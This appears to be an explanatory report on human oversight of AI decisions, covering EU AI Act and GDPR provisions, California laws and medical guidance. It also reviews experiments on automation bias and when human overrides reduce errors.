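A person who loses her benefits or her liberty has a claim to know why and to respond. Her response is useless unless it reaches someone who will consider it and can change the outcome, and if software can't do this, a human must. UNESCO recommends that people have this right, and warns that a lack of transparency could infringe the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. Heyns notes that legal systems around the world are wary of trying people in their absence, and takes this as a sign of how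 much personal contact matters in important decisions.

A hearing can correct mistakes. For example, a claimant may know that the earnings on her file belong to someone else with the same name. But many people would want a hearing even if it rarely changed the decision, because it obliges the authority to treat them as people it owes an answer.

The claim that software can't consider an objection is weaker than it used to be. A modern language model can process a letter written in ordinary words and could reopen the file if the agency gave it that power. A stronger argument for human hearings is that the claimant is owed an answer from someone who can be held to it.

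The reasons she receives may also not be the real ones. HealthExec summarises an article by Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues, who distinguish interpretable AI from explainable AI. An interpretable system uses a function simple enough for people to follow. In explainable AI, an opaque model makes the decision, and a second, simpler function approximates its outputs. A refusal letter based on the second function could list reasons that played no part in the refusal. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help clinicians understand a system, work with it more accurately and justify their decisions.

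Interpretable systems avoid this problem but may be less accurate, and critics have called a preference for them a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate ones they can't interpret. An accurate system can't save anyone if doctors refuse to use it. Suppose doctors use the opaque software, which has a 4% error rate, for only half of the 10,000 decisions and make the other half themselves. Together, they and the software would make 500 errors. An interpretable system with a 4.5% error rate would make 450 if doctors used it every time.

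In a 2025 review of this debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When AI only supports a decision, a doctor who has her own reasons for it can still explain them to the patient.

The claim to a hearing supports human review of individual cases, but only for people who want to contest a decision. A benefits agency could let software decide thousands of claims and have officials hear the few hundred that claimants dispute. Intensive care is harder because the hearing would have to come before the decision, and there may not be time.

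### Cases the system was not built for

The best argument for letting a human override software in individual cases is that doing so can improve accuracy. Software learns from data on past patients, and some new patients differ from them in ways the data don't capture. A doctor may notice the difference, so she should be able to override the software.

Toma and Yusupov go further and argue that accuracy across a population can't provide the certainty that an individual diagnosis requires. They imagine a classifier that detects 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia. When it flags a particular patient, those figures don't show whether it has flagged him wrongly. This is true, but the doctor can't be certain either, and her judgement also rests on patients she has seen before. Her advantage is knowing particular facts that the software lacks, for example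 that the blood sample came from the man in the next bed.

Doctors who are less accurate overall could still reduce the software's errors if they chose well when to override it. Suppose they override 300 of the 10,000 rankings. If 200 overrides correct an error and 100 are false overrides, the total falls from 400 errors to 300. If those numbers are reversed, it rises to 500. If all errors count equally, overriding helps only when it is right more than half the time. Finding out whether it is requires measuring doctors as they work with the software. The original comparison of 4% with 6% isn't enough, because it covers doctors who decide every case rather than those who step in when they know something the software doesn't.

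Toma and Yusupov suggest that a second algorithm could flag patients who differ greatly from those in the training data, so doctors would know which cases to check. But they warn that automating the routine cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones, and that doctors may lose expertise as a result. If a hospital gives 9,000 easy decisions to the software, its doctors may after several years get far more than 6% of the remaining 1,000 wrong.

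## Which laws require human oversight or give a right to a human decision?

Lawmakers have tried two ways of keeping people in charge of automated decisions. One is a duty to oversee, which requires the firm that builds an AI system to make it possible to supervise, and the organisation that uses it to appoint competent people to do so. The other is a right to a human decision, held by the person affected. If the intensive-care software ranked a patient last, a duty to oversee would let a regulator fine the hospital for leaving untrained staff in charge of the software, but it wouldn't let the patient insist that a doctor decide who gets the bed. A right to a human decision would, however well the hospital had trained its staff.

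In the EU, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

### What the provider must build

The AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists many of them. These include software that assesses eligibility for public benefits and health care, scores people's credit, filters job applications, helps officials examine asylum claims, helps judges apply the law, or triages emergency patients. AI in products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

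The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's rule on oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Providers can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers must also enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

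Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If the provider of the intensive-care software had few records of dialysis patients, for example, the doctors would need to know.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because a doctor can know about the bias and still have it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), question whether requiring awareness is enough when the system's design and the conditions of its use also cause the bias.

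The third item is interpreting the output correctly. If the screen shows 70% beside a patient's name, the doctor has to know whether this is the patient's chance of surviving until discharge or for five years, and whether it applies only if the patient gets the bed.

Overseers must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A doctor who needed a manager's permission to reject the ranking would hardly have this power at night, when the manager might be unavailable.

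Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state. If software controls a ventilator, shutting off the software could kill the patient, so a safe stop might mean returning the ventilator to fixed settings and sounding an alarm.

None of this requires a person to check every output. Software that booked the bed unless the doctor objected within ten minutes wouldn't automatically break Article 14, but the provider would have to show that ten minutes was enough for such a serious decision.

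Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each checker wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1%. Their mistakes won't be fully independent if they look at the same blurred picture, and will hardly be independent at all if the second checker sees the first one's answer. Requiring two checkers also means more true matches are rejected, since two people who each wrongly reject 5% of them would together reject nearly 10%.

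The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. The Act still forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage, so at least one person must take a real part in the decision.

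### Must oversight work, or only be possible?

Article 14 could require oversight that catches errors, or only a system that someone could in principle oversee. The narrower reading relies on the words "can be" and "enabled". It also fits the provider's position, since a provider may sell the same software to a hundred hospitals and cannot control how many doctors each one has on the night shift. On this reading, the provider complies by supplying a clear manual, a readable ranking and a stop button, even if every doctor approves every ranking.

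Supporters of the stricter reading can point to the word "effectively", which would add almost nothing if a stop button were enough. Oversight must also aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Overreliance is foreseeable, since the Act mentions it. If the provider planted 100 bad rankings in a realistic trial and the doctors noticed five, the provider could hardly claim that people can effectively oversee the software.

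The text best fits a requirement between these two. A provider can't guarantee what happens in each hospital, but it can test whether ordinary, competent doctors catch errors under the conditions for which it sells the software. Article 14 still sets no threshold for how many errors doctors must catch, and the courts haven't had occasion to settle the matter because the duty doesn't apply yet.

Critics doubt that the Act should rely so heavily on human oversight. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) objects that Article 14 assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, though studies have found that they often do it badly. A practitioner quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". A post on the Effective Altruism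 Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works. These are objections to the policy rather than readings of the law, but they make the narrower reading less attractive, because a rule that only requires oversight tools will protect few patients if people often miss errors even when they have every tool they need.

### What the deployer must do

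Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A nominal overseer who lacks any of these four does not meet the requirement. Poland's employment advisers would have lacked authority in offices where managers prohibited overrides, and many would also have lacked training.

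Article 26 doesn't mention time for human oversight. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read patients' charts, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A hospital could therefore argue that one doctor supervising the software across three wards has all the support she needs.

Deployers must also monitor how the system performs and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the software poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the software and tell the provider and the regulator. This duty applies to the whole system, whether or not a doctor has objected to a particular ranking. A public authority may not use a system if it finds that the system is missing from the EU's register of high-risk AI.

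Providers and deployers that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, such as public hospitals and benefits agencies. A patient can complain to the regulator (the market surveillance authority), but the Act doesn't entitle her to have the decision reversed. The Commission's AI Office can act on complaints about the AI systems it supervises directly, by investigating and by imposing daily penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover until the firm complies.

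### When the duties begin

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies needed to check compliance weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New system on the Annex III list, such as benefits or credit software | 2 December 2027 |
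| New system in a product with its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Older system intended for other users | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as "older" here if it was on the market or in use before the relevant starting date. A private hospital that buys the intensive-care software in 2027 might therefore never have to comply with Article 26, unless the provider significantly redesigns the software. The starting date for newer versions would depend on whether the software was classed as high-risk because it was an emergency triage system or because it was a medical device.

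The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A separate, stricter rule requires people assigned to oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

### The GDPR's limit on automated decisions

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing of their personal data if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples include refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. Responsibility lies with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as a bank, an agency or a hospital.

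As an exception, an organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention on request, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The exceptions are narrower for health data. A hospital whose software booked intensive-care beds based on medical records would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. An unconscious patient can't consent, so the hospital would probably need such a law.

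Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by paying someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities rejected this tactic in guidelines from 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, which means the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who approves the top name after two seconds, without opening a chart, would fail this test.

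### When a score settles the outcome

The EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a longer chain of decisions in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

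If this argument had succeeded, it would have left a gap in the woman's legal protection. The bank that refused her the loan might not know how SCHUFA had scored her, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had made no decision. The Court avoided this by treating the calculation of the score as an automated decision in its own right if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

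Under the ruling, the test is what effect the score had on the outcome rather than whether a human acted last. The ruling also means that both the company that produces the score and the company that uses it can be responsible under Article 22. The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

Whether a bank relies "strongly" on a score is a matter of degree. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is close to the case that the Court considered. If it refuses 60 of every 100, the answer is much less clear. As with Durham's police officers, frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that staff are only nominal decision-makers, but the bank would be in a better position if its records showed what else its loan officers had examined and when that had changed their minds. Without such records, the bank would find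 it hard to explain almost perfect agreement.

Someone who thinks an organisation has broken Article 22 can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for damage. The authority can order the organisation to change its practice, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A right to an explanation

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which is weaker than a right to a human decision but applies more often. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure such as the water supply. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects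 that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Because Article 86 doesn't contain the word "solely", a bank must explain the decision even if a conscientious loan officer made it with the help of a score. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the officer's role was nominal. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell people when it uses such a system to make decisions about them or help make them, since few would otherwise know to ask for an explanation.

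An explanation can show someone what to challenge in a decision, though it doesn't change the outcome. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and insists that the information must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. A letter that reported only that software had "contributed to the assessment" would not meet this requirement.

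A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that Article 86 may have a limited effect because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right. The GDPR provides a similar right, entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted this GDPR right generously, in the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of her credit score. The credit-scoring company had to explain, in a way she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. Article 86 is therefore most useful where a person really did make the decision, with support from AI.

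Article 86 covers only some medical uses of AI. It may allow a patient or her family to ask for an explanation if the intensive-care software is high-risk because it triages emergency patients, but it doesn't apply if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The starting date of Article 86's right to an explanation is also unclear. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus didn't expressly postpone Article 86, but it postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Someone refused a loan this autumn could argue that the right already exists, while the bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The bank's argument seems stronger, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list explanations among the rules that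 regulators have enforced since August.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Signing doesn't bind a state to carry out the treaty. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not done so by the end of 2025.

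Under the convention, states must adopt oversight requirements that suit the context and the risks. They must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose other measures for the rest of the private sector. The convention does not cover national defence.

States must also ensure effective remedies when AI systems violate people's human rights. People must have enough information to contest decisions that AI made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to an authority. The phrase "substantially informed" covers a decision that a judge made herself but based heavily on a risk score. The convention doesn't expressly guarantee a human decision, but its explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a suitable safeguard. Once the treaty is in force, people will usually have to rely on the national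 laws that implement it.

### California's rules for insurers and employers

California law specifies what the human must do in more detail than EU law, at least for health insurance. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, health plans and insurers may use AI to help assess whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can decide that a treatment isn't necessary.

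The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Someone who signs a batch of refusals without opening the files therefore breaks the law, even if he is a qualified doctor and every refusal is correct. This is a clearer test than "solely" or "strongly" because an inspector can check which records the reviewer opened, though it would still be difficult to show that the reviewer had thought about them.

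The restriction applies only to refusals, which a human must make. An insurer can let software approve a claim immediately, so the patient gets her treatment sooner. This fits the argument for a hearing, since few patients want to contest an approval. State regulators can inspect the software and penalise insurers. A patient can also ask for an independent medical review of a refusal, and if she wins, the insurer must follow the result. The AI Act doesn't give her a way to change the decision itself.

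In September 2026 California also banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025. The ban makes the employer responsible, but "alone" raises the same problem as "solely" in the GDPR. A warehouse manager who receives 40 names from a productivity program on Friday and dismisses all 40 on Monday has technically made every decision.

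California's privacy regulator already has a useful test for such cases, in separate rules on larger businesses' automated employment decisions. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The warehouse manager would fail this test if he looked only at the list. Workers who believe the program discriminated against them can also use the state's existing employment discrimination law, which doesn't require them to show that AI made the decision alone.

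### The medical profession's own rule

Doctors also have professional rules, which can be stricter than the law. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), which replaced a 2019 statement, introduced the principle of the "physician-in-the-loop". It requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. A nurse or bed manager who approved the ranking wouldn't satisfy this principle, and neither would a physician who reviewed it after the software had booked the bed.

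The preamble is more permissive and allows AI to work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, as long as humans remain accountable. This raises the same question about implanted defibrillators as UNESCO's paragraphs 26 and 36.

The statement also offers patients more than most laws do. It says that, where feasible, patients should be able to refuse care that involves AI and ask for an assessment by humans only. They should also be able to dispute an AI recommendation and seek redress, including when an insurer has used AI to decide what it will pay for. But the association represents national medical associations and has no power to reverse an insurer's decision or discipline a doctor. A patient would need a national law, a court or a professional regulator to enforce these rights.

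Physicians might worry about how the association divides the blame. It gives them final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment in every case, but wants legal liability to reflect what developers, hospitals and physicians each contributed to an error. A doctor could be professionally answerable for following a bad ranking while the provider paid most of the damages. The association also opposes using data about clinicians to penalise them, so a hospital that followed its advice could study how often each doctor overrode the software but couldn't punish doctors for doing so more often than their colleagues.

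## Do people notice when the AI is wrong, and does their override help?

People often miss an AI system's errors and also reject some of its correct outputs. Overrides improve decisions only if they correct more errors than they introduce, so researchers have to measure both. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with doctors, in which researchers know the right answer and control the AI's advice.

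### How often do people follow wrong advice?

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 45.5%.

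A newer experiment found a larger benefit from experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them.

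Residents early in their training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. In the malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were almost as accurate with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a sensible one (90.7%).

The advanced residents also seem to have noticed the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was sensible and 1 when it was wrong, while early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. But each group had only ten residents, and they read descriptions rather than images. Experienced radiologists also did badly in Dratsch's study, so a rotation in breast imaging may not solve the problem.

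Even people who know about AI can be swayed by its mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which wrong diagnoses from a modern language model swayed physicians' own diagnoses. Sánchez adds that these physicians had been trained in AI literacy. He warns that such studies show that reliance on AI can harm performance, but don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

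### How much of the agreement is copying?

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI hasn't necessarily copied it, because she might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a design that separates copying from independent mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A diagnostic assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in some, chosen at random.

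When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for only about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = .09). The researchers had picked difficult cases, which probably helps explain why doctors and software often made the same mistakes.

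The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they used it and 62.3% when they didn't. However, the comparison favours the assistant because the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Another way to detect copying is to ask people for their own answer first. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI system's estimates. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. In 29 others, the AI's advice corrected an expert's error.

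The experts' performance still improved on average, which is possible because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without being close enough to count as correct. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, not of the AI's errors, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had been wrong 10% of the time, the figure would be alarming, because the experts would have followed most of its errors into mistakes they hadn't made alone. It would be reassuring if the AI had been wrong half the time, since they would have done so for only a small share of its errors. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%, which are equally hard to interpret without the AI's error rate.

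Rosbach and colleagues also had the experts assess half of the images under time pressure. The experts gave up correct answers no more often under pressure, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth, which a hospital would miss if it counted only mistakes.

Wrong AI advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This probably refers to the odds, because a tenfold rise in probability would mean that the professionals were right at most 10% of the time without AI. Both results would make sense if people give the AI's advice a lot of weight and can't easily tell when it is wrong.

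### Which errors do people miss?

People catch errors they can see more easily than errors they have to work out. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and ten figures, which were presented as "according to the AI" but had been written by the researchers. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell of the table. They caught 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as an emission.

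A doctor checking the intensive-care ranking would probably have similar trouble. She could see at once that the software had a patient's age wrong, but a survival estimate based on a bad assumption looks much like a sound estimate.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work an override took. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. The second group missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

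A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. It also made little difference whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong. People's attitudes to AI before the task mattered more. Those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites this experiment, says that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

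The form of an explanation can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

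| Form of GPT-4's advice | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists gave its wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 63.3% to 80.0% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

The ranges in the third column depend on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was itself sound. Seeing a list of alternative diagnoses made radiologists far more likely to give the first one on the list when it was wrong, even though the list showed them what else the patient could have. Perhaps the list made it look as if GPT-4 had already considered the alternatives and ruled them out.

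Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the list may have been wrong on cases the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is also uncertain, because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The benefit remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction left fewer cases and probably excluded those where an explanation would have made the most difference.

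### Do experts do better at their own work?

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so accepting the AI's answer may have been a sensible way to save time.

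The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such tasks. However, the studies also differed in task difficulty and in the AI's advice, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were reading mammograms, which is part of a radiologist's job, and they still followed many of the AI's wrong suggestions.

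Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists copied a chatbot's suggestions in real care. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to the chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot asked about the patient's symptoms and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and the notes showed no significant difference between the groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

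This is good evidence that the 111 specialists didn't paste the chatbot's reports into their notes or change their usual practice to match it, but weaker evidence that they would have caught its mistakes. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and the reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in at most 5.7% of cases, though many notes were blank. If the chatbot was usually right, the specialists would have written similar notes whether they trusted it completely or ignored it. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which is enough time to read a diagnosis but hardly enough to check it.

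The trial and the experiments are therefore compatible. Experts who examine the patient themselves may have little need to copy an AI, but may still miss many of its errors when a researcher makes it wrong 30% of the time. Neither kind of study directly shows what happens when a real system makes a rare mistake in front of a busy expert, which is the question that matters most for a hospital.

### Can people make good advice worse?

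Some people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants first identified something for themselves using a guide, then saw advice and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they were significantly more likely to keep a wrong answer despite correct AI advice than to make that switch.

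In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one of the AI's figures was correct, but only someone who knew about two different methods of counting emissions from electricity could tell. 21% of participants accepted the figure, and the other 79% overrode it, probably thinking they had caught an error.

False overrides may also explain a widely discussed result in medical AI. In a 2024 trial that Toma and Yusupov describe, 26 fully qualified physicians and 24 residents worked on diagnostic cases, either with access to GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. Sánchez reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

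Automation bias can't explain this gap, because physicians who blindly copied answers that good would also have scored 92%. Either they rejected or overlooked a lot of good advice, or they never received it. They had a chatbot to consult rather than a finished answer to approve, so some may have asked it poor questions. The trial shows that giving doctors an accurate tool doesn't make them as accurate as the tool, but it doesn't measure how often they would override a correct diagnosis on their screen.

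Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern beyond medicine when they combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 (summarised in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while teams that created content, such as text, did better.

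The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The team usually outperformed both when the people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are better at the task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, didn't show the overall loss, so it may not be a fixed feature of such teams.

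Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model did better than either the model or people alone. The participants seem to have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If so, they succeeded because they knew things the model didn't, and this advantage will shrink as models learn more. On factual questions, participants who kept questioning the model were less likely to be right.

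Their own experiments used questions that participants probably couldn't answer unaided. In one, 192 people consulted a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In the other experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

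Clinical trials in which AI helps doctors find disease during screening and examinations are more encouraging, but they tested whether AI helps doctors rather than whether doctors' overrides help. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found growths that can become cancer in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. AI improved the doctors' work in both trials, but testing whether the doctors improved the AI's work would also have required a group for whom the AI decided alone.

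For written diagnosis, Cusacovich and colleagues cite a randomised trial, later than the 2024 one, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance in patient-care tasks. They suggest that the benefit may depend on training and on how doctors work with the model, not just on having access to it.

### When does override reduce errors?

Three numbers determine whether human review leaves fewer errors than the AI would make alone. Let e be the AI's error rate. Let d be the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. Let f be the false-override rate, the share of correct outputs that she rejects and replaces with something wrong.

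After her review, two groups of errors remain. She misses a share 1 − d of the AI's errors, which leaves e × (1 − d). She also spoils a share f of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − e) × f. The total error rate is therefore:

total error = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

Review helps if this total is smaller than e. Subtracting e from both sides gives the condition:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

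Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. In 10,000 decisions, the AI makes 500 errors, of which she corrects 200 and misses 300. Whether her review reduces the total number of errors depends on how many of the 9,500 correct outputs she wrongly overrides.

| Who decides | AI errors left | Errors the reviewer adds | Total errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
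| AI alone | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| AI and reviewer, f = 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 | 3.95% |
| AI and reviewer, f = 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 | 5.85% |

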